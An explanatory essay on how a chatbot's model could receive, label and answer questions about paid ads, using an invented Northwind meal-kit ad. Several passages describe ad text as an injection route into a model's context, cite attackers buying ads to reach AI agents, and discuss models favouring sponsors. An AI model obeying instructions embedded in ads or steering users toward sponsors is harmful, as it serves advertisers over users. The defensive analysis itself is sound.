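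A useful briefing would explain which plans carry ads, that advertisers pay for the ads, that a separate system selects them, and that the answering model can't see them. It would also explain how to share, hide or report an ad, and where to find out why it appeared. OpenAI's help page already covers all of this.

The briefing should also explain how to get rid of ads, because a wrong answer could cost the user money. A user on the free plan can turn ads off in the settings without paying, but then gets fewer messages and loses some tools, such as image generation and deep research. Upgrading to Plus or Pro is the better-known way. When Awan, the head of the ads product, went through the user's controls on the podcast, he mentioned only the paid plans as a way to stop ads completely, although OpenAI's launch post of the same day included the free option. A model that relies on its training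 could easily leave it out too.

These facts change quickly. A briefing written in February would have described ads as appearing below replies in the United States, and by late October it would have been wrong about both the countries and the formats. An outdated briefing could be worse than none, because the model would state old facts with more confidence. The operator could avoid this by generating the briefing from the same source as its help page.

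Some facts depend on the account and the chat. OpenAI shows no ads to Plus subscribers or in Temporary Chats, so asking these users whether they meant an ad would only confuse them. The service could tell the model when ads are impossible. It could also tell the model when an ad is on the screen, without naming the advertiser or including any of the ad's text. The model would then have good reason to suspect that "that one" refers to the ad. But this would send one piece of information from the ad system to the answering model, and OpenAI says that its ad services send nothing back. A strict separation is also easier to explain and audit than one with a small exception.

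### Letting the model look up the ad

A designer could also give the answering model a tool that fetches the displayed ad. When the user asked "Is that one any good?", the model would call the tool, get Northwind's headline and description, and discuss the right product. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe such a tool, but the necessary data seems to exist. *How ChatGPT serves ads* showed that each ad arrives as a structured record with separate fields, which software could easily pass to a model.

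A lookup could even cover ads that are no longer on screen. The menu for sharing an ad is attached to the ad, so it presumably disappears when an image-generation ad does. But OpenAI's launch post showed an ad history in the settings, with the brand and time of each ad the user had viewed. A tool with access to this history could find an ad the user saw a minute ago.

The lookup's weakness is that the model has to decide when a question refers to an ad. In an invented example, users type "that one" or something similar 1,000 times with an ad on the screen, and they mean the ad in 50 cases. A model that recognises 90% of those 50 and mistakes 5% of the other 950 for questions about the ad would make 45 correct lookups and about 48 mistaken ones. More generally, if few ambiguous questions concern ads, even a fairly accurate model will often fetch an ad that nobody asked about. Each mistaken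 lookup puts advertiser text into the context without the user's knowledge.

Pressing a button avoids this because the user has clearly chosen the ad. A lookup could come close to that by first returning only the advertiser's name. The model would ask "Do you mean the Northwind Meals ad?" and fetch the rest if the user said yes. The user would answer one more question but wouldn't need to know about the menu. For a service that carries ads, this seems a reasonable improvement on OpenAI's default, provided the model reliably waits for the answer.

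### Putting every ad into the context

At the other extreme, the service could add each ad to the context as soon as it appeared. The model could then always identify the ad a user meant by "that one". It could also mention, without being asked, that a price applied only to a first order.

But if the Northwind ad under the first reply entered the context, it would still be there several questions later when the user asked, "Should we just get food delivered on weekdays?" The model could draw on the $4.99 price and the freshness claim in its answer. The user might never have noticed the ad, and would have no reason to suspect that it had influenced the answer. Ads would also accumulate in a long chat, so after four of them, every further reply would have four companies' sales copy in its context.

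The company that won the ad auction would then also have its text in the model's context, while its rival wouldn't. The ad could influence answers even if nobody had instructed the model to favour a sponsor. Telling the model to disregard the ads might not help much, since two of the models Wu and colleagues tested favoured the sponsor more in most cases when told to put the customer first.

In some AI agents, the model already reads the ads. Pouryousef and colleagues studied the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent call outside tools, such as a product search. The agent's model chooses a tool and fills in the query, and whatever the tool returns, including any ads, goes into the model's context. The user learns about those ads only if the model passes them on, whereas ChatGPT shows its ads to the user and keeps them from the model.

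The researchers sent generated queries to tools on almost 89,000 public servers and confirmed ads in the results of 226. They checked each ad for five kinds of disclosure:

| What the ad discloses to the model | Share of 6,499 ads |
|---|---|
| The name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| A separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
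| The reason for its selection | 5.5% |

The average ad had 0.8 of the five elements. Nearly two thirds of the ad links also hid their destination, so a model would have to open the link to find out where it led. Ads in structured data fields averaged 3.0 elements, compared with 1.17 for ads with a marker in the text, partly because a structured field separates and labels an ad by definition.

The tools adapted their ads to the query. Pouryousef and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of ads as the number of ads in both sets divided by the number of distinct ads in either, so identical sets score 1. When they repeated a query, the overlap averaged 0.94. It fell by 0.42 when they changed the topic, and by 0.40 when they kept the topic but changed the intent, for example by asking to buy the product online. For 45% of the tools, the topic made no difference to the ads. When ads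 do follow the query, the advertiser text in the model's context tends to be about what the user will ask next. Each tool's disclosures stayed the same whether or not the user intended to buy.

These figures measure what tools return, so they don't show how often such an ad changes a model's answer. They also overstate the labelling problem for a chatbot with its own ads, because on about half of the 226 servers, the operators had inserted the ads themselves, each in their own way. OpenAI controls the format of every ad in ChatGPT and could label them all. Consistent labels would help the model attribute claims to the advertiser, but the sales copy would still be in its context.

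Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each ad in a tool's results carry a standard annotation stating that the item is paid for, who the advertiser is, why the ad was selected and where the link leads. Because a model can drop or reword a label it receives as text, the user's software could display the annotation next to the item regardless of what the model wrote. Users would then know which items were paid for, though they still wouldn't know how the model's advice would have read without the ads.

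Adding every displayed ad to a chatbot's context would also create a security risk, because anyone whose ad passed review could get text into that context for the price of an ad. Pouryousef and colleagues cite research in which attackers bought ordinary web ads to place malicious content where AI agents would read it.

### Carrying no ads

The best-known case against ads in chatbots is *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic promises that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's replies, and that Claude will not include product placements users didn't ask for.

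Anthropic says that people expect a mix of paid and unpaid material on search engines and social media and are used to sorting through it, but that they reveal more about themselves in conversations with an assistant. It analyzed conversations with Claude and found that an appreciable portion involved sensitive or deeply personal topics, though it gives no percentage. It argues that ads would feel out of place in such conversations and would often be inappropriate.

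Anthropic also argues that ads change an assistant's incentives. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress, habits or the bedroom itself. An assistant that depends on ads would also consider whether the conversation offers a chance to sell something. Anthropic accepts that the two aims may often lead to the same answer, but is concerned that users would have to wonder each time whether a suggestion had a commercial motive.

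OpenAI could reply that it keeps ads out of the answers, but Anthropic objects to separate ads too. It argues that they would intrude on a space meant for thinking and give the company a reason to maximise the time people spend with the assistant, even though the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic concedes that more transparent or opt-in ads might avoid some of these problems, but it expects advertising to expand once revenue targets depend on it. None of the first four choices in the table resolves this objection, because it concerns the company's incentives and would apply even if the answering model never read the ads.

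OpenAI's best-known reply was to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, not to the essay. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest" and wrote that OpenAI would never run ads in the way they depicted. His main argument was that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI also wants to reach billions of people who can't pay for a subscription. In the longer text quoted in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*, he added that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the United States, and that this gives OpenAI a "differently-shaped problem".

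A few weeks earlier, Altman had described these users differently, writing that many people want to use a lot of AI and "don't want to pay", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. The access argument for ads is much stronger for people who can't pay than for people who would rather not, and ads on the free plan reach both.

The free plan has an ad-free option, so ads pay for a larger amount of free use rather than free access itself. Awan made this case on the podcast, where he described the frustration of a free service that stops after five questions. Anthropic also has a free version of Claude, which it funds through subscriptions and business contracts, and it says it may consider cheaper plans and regional pricing. Judging Altman's argument would require comparing how much free use each company provides, and neither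 gave those figures.

Access doesn't resolve the concern about incentives, which OpenAI has addressed elsewhere. It says that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and Awan said that the company ranks user trust first, followed by user value, advertiser value and revenue. The podcast's host, Andrew Mayne, asked whether the model would still be kept separate from the ads in ten years, when a whole division might be responsible for ad revenue. Awan replied that trust is OpenAI's core business, so it has no incentive to drift. He is predicting how OpenAI will weigh its interests once it is used to the money, and Anthropic predicts the opposite.

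The record since February is too short to decide between them. Advertising in ChatGPT has spread to many more countries and to new formats, as Anthropic would expect, but there's no evidence that it has changed the answers. In March, OpenAI reported that ads hadn't affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. It published no figures, and measures of trust would miss any bias that users hadn't noticed. Anthropic hasn't ruled out changing its own position, and says it would be open about its reasons if it had to revisit the decision.

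Users may ask about ads even on a service that doesn't show any. A user can paste Northwind's ad into Claude and ask whether the kit is any good. Ads can also arrive through tools. Anthropic wants users, not advertisers, to initiate any dealings with third parties, but a product search started by a user may still return affiliate links that aren't marked as paid.

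## Sharing one ad with the model: what to pass, how to mark it, how long to keep it

ChatGPT's answering model doesn't receive ads by default, so a user who wants to discuss one has to share it. According to OpenAI, selecting "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's three-dot menu shares that ad with ChatGPT so that it can answer questions about it. This is *ad sharing*, a user action that adds only the selected ad to the answering model's context.

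Screenshots from May 2026 match this account. Snyder, in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, reproduces a Hilton ad that appeared under an answer about sights in Washington DC. Its menu offered four options: hide the ad, learn more about it, ask ChatGPT about it, or report it. (Snyder is a lawyer at the NAI, a self-regulatory body for digital advertising companies.)

OpenAI promises that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's replies about shared ads. The company can make sure that Northwind doesn't pay for, edit or approve the reply, but it would find it much harder to keep a promise that also covered the exposure effect.

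Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications when the US test began, said on a podcast that the feature "will reinforce neutrality". According to MediaPost's *Simo*, some advertisers dislike it, but she expects it to push them to fix their products or their messages. That would happen only if many users asked about ads and the answers were critical enough to reduce a weak advertiser's sales. There appear to be no published figures on how often users share an ad.

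OpenAI doesn't say which parts of an ad reach the model, whether the model opens the landing page, or whether the model is told that the placement is paid. A designer of a similar feature would have to decide all three.

### Which parts of the ad to pass

The advertiser's name is the easiest choice of what to pass, because without it the model can't say whose ad this is or look for independent reviews. Chu and Hou found with skincare brands that a famous name can sway a model that has little other information, but the remedy is to give the model better facts about the product. The logo adds almost nothing once the model has the name.

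The user is most likely to ask about the headline and description, which are also the sales copy. A service could have another model reduce them to bare claims, such as "price claimed: $4.99 a serving" and "ranking claimed: first for freshness, rater not named". Wang's results suggest that removing the praise would help. But a user who asks "What does 'rated #1' mean here?" is asking about the exact words, and a summary might drop the phrase that makes an offer misleading. The service should therefore give the model the original wording, even if it adds a plain list of claims. If the ad is in a different language from the conversation, the user may also just want a translation.

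Images are harder to handle. An ad can put a price or a condition in the picture, so a model that received only the text fields might miss "new customers only" in small print at the bottom. The user might also ask about a dish in the photograph. But an image mixes words and scenery, so the model has to work out which parts are claims. A transcript of the words would help, but the model would still need the image, because transcription software is most likely to miss the small print. Some ads shown during image generation contain several images from one advertiser, and the model would need all of them to answer a question about "the second one".

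The landing page may include facts that the ad leaves out, such as the delivery fee and the terms of an introductory price. It is also likely to be the longest piece of advertiser text, and the advertiser may change it after the ad starts running. Passing the link and letting the model open the page only when necessary would limit the sales copy in the context. For example, the model could answer "What is this ad?" without opening the page.

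Opening the page could distort Northwind's traffic figures. OpenAI lets advertisers add tracking codes to their links so that their own software can count visits from ChatGPT ads. OpenAI's review crawlers, which check landing pages, may use links with these codes, and the advertiser's software may then count the crawlers as paid traffic, although OpenAI doesn't bill for their visits. A model that opened the full link could be counted in the same way. The service could avoid this by removing the codes first or by keeping its own copy of the page. A stored copy would also let an auditor check later what the model had read, but it could go out of date.

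The model should receive the ad's introduction, "For evenings with no time to shop, here is a meal-kit service", with a clear label that identifies the ad system as its author, since neither Northwind nor the answering model wrote it. A user who takes the line for the chatbot's own words may ask, "Why did you say this was for evenings with no time to shop?" A model without the introduction couldn't make sense of the question. If the introduction is unlabeled, the model might treat the line as its own and defend it. It could also treat the line as evidence of why the ad appeared, when the line only connects the ad to the chat.

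Advertisers also supply context hints, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords for which their products may be relevant. Northwind's might read "couples who are tired of cooking". The hints apply to a whole group of ads and don't guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation, so they can't reliably answer "Why am I seeing this?" A model that saw Northwind's hint would probably still offer it as the reason for the ad, and might tell the user that they seem tired of cooking. The hint is also a sales argument that the user never saw. OpenAI's list of what each ad includes omits these hints, and there is good reason to leave them out of the shared record too.

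The record should mark the placement as paid, because the model can't otherwise explain its commercial relationship with Northwind accurately. This may disadvantage the advertiser, since "Sponsored" labels made most of the models in Wang's study less likely to choose an item. The record can omit the bid amount, which contains no information about the meal kit and which few users would need.

### A sample record

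The invented record below shows how a service could pass the Northwind ad to the model. It is in YAML, a common text format for labelled data. OpenAI hasn't published its own record.

```yaml
shared_ad:
  shared_by: the user, from the ad's menu
  first_shown: 12 November 2026
  placement: paid for by Northwind Meals
  chosen_by: OpenAI's ad system
  endorsed_by_openai: no
  parts:
    - advertiser_name: "Northwind Meals"
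      author: advertiser
    - headline: "$4.99 a serving, rated #1 for freshness"
      author: advertiser
    - description: "Dinner kits for two. Try it tonight."
      author: advertiser
    - image: attached
      text_in_image: "Dinner in 20 minutes"
      author: advertiser
    - landing_page: link attached, tracking codes removed
      page_text: not opened
      author: advertiser
    - introduction: "For evenings with no time to shop, here is a meal-kit service."
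      author: OpenAI's ad system
```

The date matters because prices and offers expire. The line about endorsement follows OpenAI's help page, where OpenAI tells users that an ad's appearance doesn't mean it recommends the product. "Not opened" stops the model from answering as if it had read the terms.

The service has to fill in the labels itself, because if Northwind could write the "author" or "placement" lines, they would be no more reliable than its headline.

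The author recorded for an ad is sometimes not the one who drafted it. Search Engine Land describes a tool in OpenAI's ad platform that drafts an ad from the advertiser's website and campaign settings. The advertiser then reviews, edits and approves it. If Northwind had used this tool, "author: advertiser" would be wrong about who drafted the ad, though Northwind would still be responsible for it. "Drafted by OpenAI's ad tool, approved by advertiser" would be accurate, and would let the chatbot give a more honest reply than a flat no to a user who asked "Did you write this?"

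### Why the ad's text can't give the model instructions

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a public document it describes as its formal framework for model behavior (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 27 edition, OpenAI (2025) ranks sources of instructions by authority. Fixed rules in the document, called root rules, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules and messages, instructions from developers who build on the model, the user's requests, and default guidelines that context can override. Quoted text, images, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model must treat any instructions in them as information rather than as commands to follow.

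According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and again on August 18, 2026. The changes listed for those editions don't mention this rule, though each edition also includes small unlisted edits.

Ads need the rule because their text comes from outside companies, which should have no say in what the model does for the user.

In the Northwind record, "Try it tonight" is grammatically an instruction. Under the rule, the model may report the ad's call to order tonight, but the phrase is no reason for the model to urge the user to order. A user can still authorize the model to follow instructions in an ad. If the user types "Follow the steps in the ad and tell me what the discount comes to", the model should use those steps for that calculation, because the user asked for it. The request doesn't authorize the model to follow the ad's instructions for anything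 else.

The format of the record helps the model apply the rule. OpenAI advises developers to put outside material in blocks reserved for untrusted text where these are available, and otherwise in YAML, JSON or XML. Without clear boundaries, it can be extremely hard for a model to distinguish outside text from the developer's own instructions. A direction inside the record, such as "attribute all claims to the advertiser", would have no authority either, so it belongs in OpenAI's system message instead.

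The rule covers commands but not claims. "Rated #1 for freshness" doesn't tell the model to do anything, so a model could follow the rule and still repeat the claim as fact. Another root rule forbids the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI, which is relevant to the payment effect but not the exposure effect. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so tests are needed to show whether they follow either rule.

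### Pasted ads and screenshots

The user could instead copy the ad's words into the chat or upload a screenshot. The Model Spec also gives images, including screenshots, no authority. It says that when a user pastes outside text without quotation marks, the model should try to work out where that text begins and ends, and treat it as quoted.

The model can't identify the source of text as reliably when the user supplies it. Suppose the user types, "Is this any good? $4.99 a serving, rated #1 for freshness." The second sentence could come from a ChatGPT ad, a magazine's website or a friend's message. The user may have left out a condition, or copied the ad system's introduction along with Northwind's text. A screenshot preserves more, perhaps including the word "Sponsored". But it may also show the end of the chatbot's reply directly above the ad, and the model then has to separate its own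 words from the advertiser's.

A careful reply would refer to "the text you pasted" and say it looks like advertising copy. It shouldn't claim or deny that Northwind advertises on ChatGPT, because the pasted text doesn't establish either. Because a "Sponsored" label often counts against an item, the same sentence might also be judged more favorably when a user pastes it than when they share it from the menu. No published test appears to have compared the two.

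Pasting an ad works in other companies' chatbots, and a screenshot can preserve an ad that disappears when the chatbot finishes an image. Pasting also lets the user decide how much to share. Someone who pastes only "$4.99 a serving" and asks how it compares with groceries gives the model the relevant claim without the ad's praise for the product.

### After the answer

Follow-up questions are the best reason to keep a shared ad in the context. A user who has just asked whether the kit is cheaper than groceries may next ask whether "Dinner kits for two" means two servings or two dinners, and shouldn't have to open the menu again. OpenAI doesn't say how long the ad stays available within a chat.

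A shared ad can cause mistakes after the user changes the subject. When a model can't tell whether the user is following up or has moved on, the Model Spec says to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, if that is plausible. That default makes sense for a user's instructions but less so for an ad. If the user returns to the lentils and eggs and then asks, "What would two weeks cost?", the model could price the dinner plan or the kit. The user knows the ad is in the chat because they put it there, so they could spot a mistake if the reply named what it was pricing.

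A long ChatGPT conversation can exceed what the model can process. The service then shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts remain. The Northwind record might be cut while a later reply containing the words "at $4.99 a serving" is kept. The model would then have the price from its own earlier answer, without the label that identified it as Northwind's claim.

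A designer could keep the full record while the user is still asking about the ad, then replace it with a short note: "The user shared a paid ad from Northwind Meals on 12 November. Any Northwind prices in earlier replies are the advertiser's claims." This would keep the attribution and remove most of the sales copy. The system would have to be able to restore the full record, since the user might come back to the ad an hour later.

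OpenAI says that if the user has turned on the "reference chat history" setting, ChatGPT can also refer back in future chats to a conversation about an ad shared through "Ask ChatGPT". Viewing, hiding, reporting or clicking an ad doesn't add anything to ChatGPT's memory. So asking a sceptical question about a meal kit ad may leave the answering model more to draw on later than clicking the ad and buying the kit.

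Weeks later, the same user might ask for another dinner plan, and ChatGPT might reply, "You could also try Northwind, which you were looking at last month." If there is no ad on the screen and the user has forgotten the earlier conversation, the suggestion would look like the chatbot's own, although it began as a paid placement. OpenAI doesn't say whether future chats can draw on the ad's text, the user's question or only a summary. Whichever it is, it should be stored with a note that the product came from an ad, so that the reply can include "You asked me about their ad in November."

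### How a question can help choose the next ad

Sharing an ad gives the answering model text from the ad system. The conversation that follows can then affect which ads the user sees, because the ad system uses the current chat to select them. If ad personalization is on, OpenAI also uses the model's personalized replies as a signal.

The two flows can form a loop. Northwind's ad appears, the user shares it, and the model replies that the price may exclude delivery and that other meal kits cost less. The ad system can then use a conversation about meal kit prices, when before it had only a request for cheap dinners. It might display a rival's ad under the reply, and the user might share that one too.

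In the earlier auction example, Northwind's $4 bid beat its rival's $5 bid, at a price of about $3.33 a click. Suppose the rival also sells meal kits, and the new conversation raises Northwind's relevance score from 0.6 to 0.8 and the rival's from 0.4 to 0.7. Multiplying bid by score now gives 3.2 for Northwind and 3.5 for the rival, so the rival wins and pays 3.2 ÷ 0.7, or about $4.57 a click. After a sceptical question about Northwind, a competitor's ad appears below the answer and a click costs 37% more, although neither company changed its bid. These scores are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published how much a question about an ad changes the real ones.

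None of this violates answer independence, which only concerns whether ads influence answers. The next ad may be useful, for instance by leading the user to a cheaper kit. But a reply that names several products gives the ad system more to match ads against, so the operator has a commercial reason to prefer such replies even when no ad has reached the model. The Model Spec's ban on pursuing revenue is meant to keep that interest from influencing the model's behavior. There is no evidence that this interest has affected ChatGPT's replies.

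The loop could also continue in the user's other chats. Snyder distinguishes matching an ad to the topic of a conversation from using what a person wrote to build a lasting profile. He compares the first to placing an ad beside a web page. He recommends that services use the least specific signal that still keeps ads relevant and limit how long they keep advertising topics. Here, the ad system might keep "meal kits" for a short time and discard the detail that the household is short of money. Snyder's proposal comes from within the ad industry. He works for an industry body, and three of its members, Criteo, Kargo and Adobe, have already integrated with ChatGPT's advertising.

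A stricter design would exclude both the shared record and the questions about it from ad selection. Otherwise, if the ad system treats the record as part of the chat, Northwind's own wording might influence which ads follow. OpenAI doesn't say whether the system does this. With the exclusion, the operator would lose a strong sign of what the user may buy, but users could ask about an ad without prompting more ads like it.

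### Removing a shared ad

The answering model draws on chats and memory, while the ad system also keeps its own history of ads and topics. Clearing chats and memory doesn't clear the ad history, or vice versa, so the right control depends on what the user wants to stop.

| What the user does | What it stops | What it costs or leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a new chat | The ad is no longer in the current chat | The dinner plan stays behind too, and chat history may bring the ad back |
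| Deletes the chat | The ad and the answers about it leave the chat list | The dinner plan goes too, and a memory already saved from the chat may remain |
| Turns off "reference chat history" | Later chats can't refer to the conversation | They can't refer to other past conversations either |
| Deletes ads data | The ad system stops using the stored ad history and topics | The chat remains, and removal from OpenAI's servers can take 30 days |
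| Turns off "Past chats and memory" in the ad controls | Past chats stop informing ads | The current chat still informs them, and later chats may still mention Northwind |
| Turns off ad personalization | Other chats, ad history and topics stop informing ads | Ads continue, based on the current chat, and may be less relevant |
| Switches the free plan to Ads-Free | No more ads appear | The user gets fewer messages and tools, and the shared ad stays in the chat |

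"Delete ads data" is the most likely to mislead, because a user could reasonably expect it to remove an ad they had discussed. OpenAI does state in its description that deleting this data doesn't affect chats.

OpenAI's help page lists no control that removes only the shared ad from a chat. Deleting the ad's record would not be enough, because the model's replies may repeat its price and freshness claim. The control could also offer to delete those replies, or attach a note that they used information from an ad the user has since removed.

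A user who wants to leave no trace can copy Northwind's text from the original chat and ask about it in a Temporary Chat, which shows no ads and neither uses nor updates memory. The model then answers without the household's history, which might have helped it judge the price, and without a label confirming that the text came from a paid ad.

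## Writing a fair answer about the advertised product

The answering model has the Northwind ad in its context and has to give an opinion of the meal kit. A fair answer is the one it would give on the same facts if the company had paid nothing.

Applying this definition means imagining that Northwind never bought an ad from OpenAI and that the user found its meal kit somewhere else. The kit, its price and the household are the same. If the model would tell that user the kit is too expensive, it should tell the real user so too. The real answer should differ only in mentioning that Northwind is a paying advertiser.

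A comparison "on the same facts" has to include what the ad establishes about the product but leave out Northwind's wording. If the imagined user pasted in the same ad, its wording could bias both answers equally, and they would match. The model that scored the kit 6 from independent facts scored it 7 after reading the ad. The fair score is 6 if the ad added only enthusiasm, but a higher score would be fair if the ad also revealed that delivery was free, because the facts would have changed.

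The model loses little by ignoring the advertiser's payment when it judges the kit, because the ad doesn't show why the company could outbid its rivals. A company can pay more for each new customer if it expects customers to come back, so heavy advertising might be a sign of quality. But it can also pay more if it makes a large profit on each box, which doesn't benefit the buyer.

### Equal praise, suspicion and refusal

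To answer fairly, the model should apply the same standard to Northwind's meal kit and a rival's and report the result, even if it is lopsided. If Northwind charges twice as much for a similar box, a reply with a compliment for each company hides the price difference, which matters most to someone who wants cheap dinners.

Marking the kit down because it is advertised would also be unfair, since a "Sponsored" label contains no information about the food. In the experiments described earlier, these labels made most models less likely to choose an item, which could be mistaken for healthy scepticism. The model does have good reason to doubt Northwind's claims, because Northwind wrote them to sell kits, but it would have the same reason if they were printed on the box and Northwind had never paid OpenAI.

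An operator worried about bias might instead tell its model not to judge advertisers. The model would then treat advertisers differently, since it would still assess a meal kit from a company that bought no ads, and weak products would benefit most. The user would have only Northwind's own description to rely on.

### The Model Spec on agendas and revenue

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) forbids the model from steering users, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI counts concealing relevant facts as steering, along with "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". A reply that praised the kit's convenience but left out the delivery fee could break this rule without saying anything false. The honesty rule similarly forbids the model from deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

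The rule on revenue is a root rule, so no message can override it. The model may pursue only the goals its instructions entail, and OpenAI's first example of a forbidden extra goal is "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". In the accompanying example, a user on the free plan is thinking of upgrading, but money is tight and they need only quick coding hints and help with emails. A good reply compares the plans and adds that the free one may be enough, while a bad one urges the user to upgrade. OpenAI allows the model to recommend a paid plan when it is the best fit, but because of the possible conflict of interest, the model shouldn't steer users towards paying unless this clearly suits the goals and circumstances they have described.

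The Northwind question is similar, because the user wants to save money and a company gains if they spend it. Here OpenAI's income comes from an advertiser instead of a subscription. But OpenAI's list of forbidden goals is not exhaustive, so promoting Northwind for Northwind's sake is presumably forbidden too.

The revenue rule may leave a gap, because it limits the goals a model adopts by itself but lets the model consider revenue where this is strictly necessary for following instructions. If OpenAI put "favour our sponsors" in a system message, the model could treat the promotion as an instruction. The honesty rule might not prevent this either, because an explicit system-level instruction can override it. The clearest protection is OpenAI's commitment, in its March 2026 post on the Model Spec, never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such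 as ChatGPT. Users don't normally see those messages, so they have to trust OpenAI to keep this commitment.

OpenAI introduced a new edition of the document on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition groups the guidance under five values, including honesty and human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two editions similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The rules on agendas and revenue have therefore probably survived in substance, though perhaps not word for word. Objectivity remains one of the firmer defaults, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

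### A procedure for answering

The rules describe good behavior in general terms. For a question about an advertised product, the model could work through these steps:

1. Identify what the user wants to find out, and by what standard.
2. Attribute the ad's claims to the advertiser.
3. Separate checkable claims from *puffery*, which is praise too vague to be true or false.
4. Look for evidence that the advertiser didn't write.
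5. Compare the product with the alternatives, including buying nothing.
6. State what is still unknown, if it could affect the decision.
7. Give a verdict.

The user's earlier messages often show what standard to judge the product by. A user who asked for cheap dinners and then types "Is this any good?" probably cares about cost, so the model can judge the kit mainly on price and say so. Infobae describes a similar case in the new Model Spec, in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it.

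In the 2025 edition, OpenAI tells the model that the factual part of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A user who asks "This looks like a bargain, right?" should get the same price per serving as one who asks "This is a rip-off, isn't it?"

The next table sorts the wording of the Northwind ad.

| Northwind's words | Kind of statement | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
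| "$4.99 a serving" | Checkable | The full terms, including delivery and how long the price lasts |
| "Rated #1 for freshness" | Checkable only if Northwind names the rater | The rating itself, its date and the products compared |
| "Dinner kits for two" | Checkable but ambiguous | The number of servings in a box |
| "Dinner in 20 minutes" | Checkable | Reports from people who have cooked the kits |
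| "Try it tonight" | A call to order, which may imply fast delivery | The earliest delivery date |

A slogan like "the tastiest dinners around" would be pure puffery, and the model could disregard it without having to rebut it. None of this ad's claims are pure puffery, and the freshness claim needs more attention because it resembles evidence.

The comparison should include the option of buying nothing, because this user already has a dinner plan. Comparing Northwind only with other meal kits would assume that the user needs one.

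OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does. The 2025 edition ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong one. The model should therefore state without hedging any sum it can work out. If the user cares about freshness, it should say that it can't confirm the freshness rating. Otherwise, it can leave the subject out.

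Someone who asks whether a kit is cheaper than groceries wants a yes or a no. If the model doesn't give one, the most definite statement on the screen may be Northwind's. Some designers might leave out the verdict so that users can decide for themselves, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that helping users make their own decisions is one aim of the new Model Spec. But users can still disagree with a verdict if the model includes its reasons and figures.

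### Whether to form a view before reading the ad

If the service called the model twice, the model could assess the kit before reading Northwind's ad. The first call would contain the conversation and the fact that the user is considering a meal kit. The second would add the ad and the model's notes from the first. Telling the model to ignore the ad at first would be a weaker precaution, because the ad would still be in its context.

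It is uncertain how much this would help, because the advertising experiments described earlier didn't compare models that had committed to an opinion beforehand with models that hadn't. They do suggest that a first opinion can have its own biases. If the first call included Northwind's name and little else, the model might judge the company mainly by how well known it is, as Chu and Hou's models did with skincare brands. The model might also stick to its first opinion too firmly, for example by defending its claim that meal kits are poor value against an unusually good offer.

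One-sided information can bias a model's recommendation even if the model isn't told who the sponsor is. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, the recommending model was never told which product was sponsored, but slanted questions to the shopper still led it to favour the sponsor. A second model, from another company, was given the same 120 sets of questions and answers and made the same choice as the first every time. Checking a recommendation with another model is therefore little protection if both models receive the same skewed information.

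It might be better to use the first call to set the standard and leave the verdict open. Before it sees the ad, the model could note that a kit has to cost less per serving than the household's groceries, including delivery and after any introductory offer ends. It would then look for those figures in the ad, where "rated #1 for freshness" would supply none of them. The successful user prompts in Maier and colleagues' tests, including the one for a neutral table, also supplied a criterion. The extra call would cost money and delay the answer, and it would add little when the user has already set the standard, as in "Is this cheaper than groceries?"

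### Is Northwind cheaper than groceries?

Suppose Northwind's landing page lists boxes of eight servings at $4.99 a serving for the first box and $9.99 a serving for later boxes, plus $10.99 delivery per box.

| | First box | Each later box |
|---|---|---|
| Eight servings | $39.92 | $79.92 |
| Delivery | $10.99 | $10.99 |
| Total | $50.91 | $90.91 |
| Cost per serving | $6.36 | $11.36 |

Northwind's advertised price of $4.99 per serving is accurate, but it excludes delivery, which adds $1.37 to each serving. After the first box, the full cost per serving is more than twice the advertised price. Even with the first-box discount, a household that takes four boxes pays $323.64 for 32 servings, or $10.11 each.

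Suppose also that the user spends about $2.50 a serving on the lentils, eggs and pasta. Eight servings then cost $20, which is $30.91 less than the first box and $70.91 less than each later one. Even if the household threw away a third of its food, each serving eaten would cost $3.75.

If the user hasn't said what they spend, the model can give them a threshold to compare with their own costs, so they don't have to reveal their budget. The first box saves money only if a home-cooked serving costs more than $6.36, and later boxes only if it costs more than $11.36.

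A poor answer repeats the ad:

> Yes, it can be! At just $4.99 a serving, Northwind is an affordable way to get dinner for two, and it's rated #1 for freshness. It's ideal for evenings when you have no time to shop.

This reply presents Northwind's claims as facts and leaves out the delivery fee and the later price. The model takes the last sentence from the ad system's introduction and presents it as its own advice. The reply also never mentions what the user spends on groceries, although the user asked about that.

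An overcorrected answer attacks the advertiser:

> I'd be careful, because this is a paid ad. Meal-kit companies use low introductory prices to trap people, and "rated #1" claims are usually meaningless. I'd avoid Northwind and stick with groceries.

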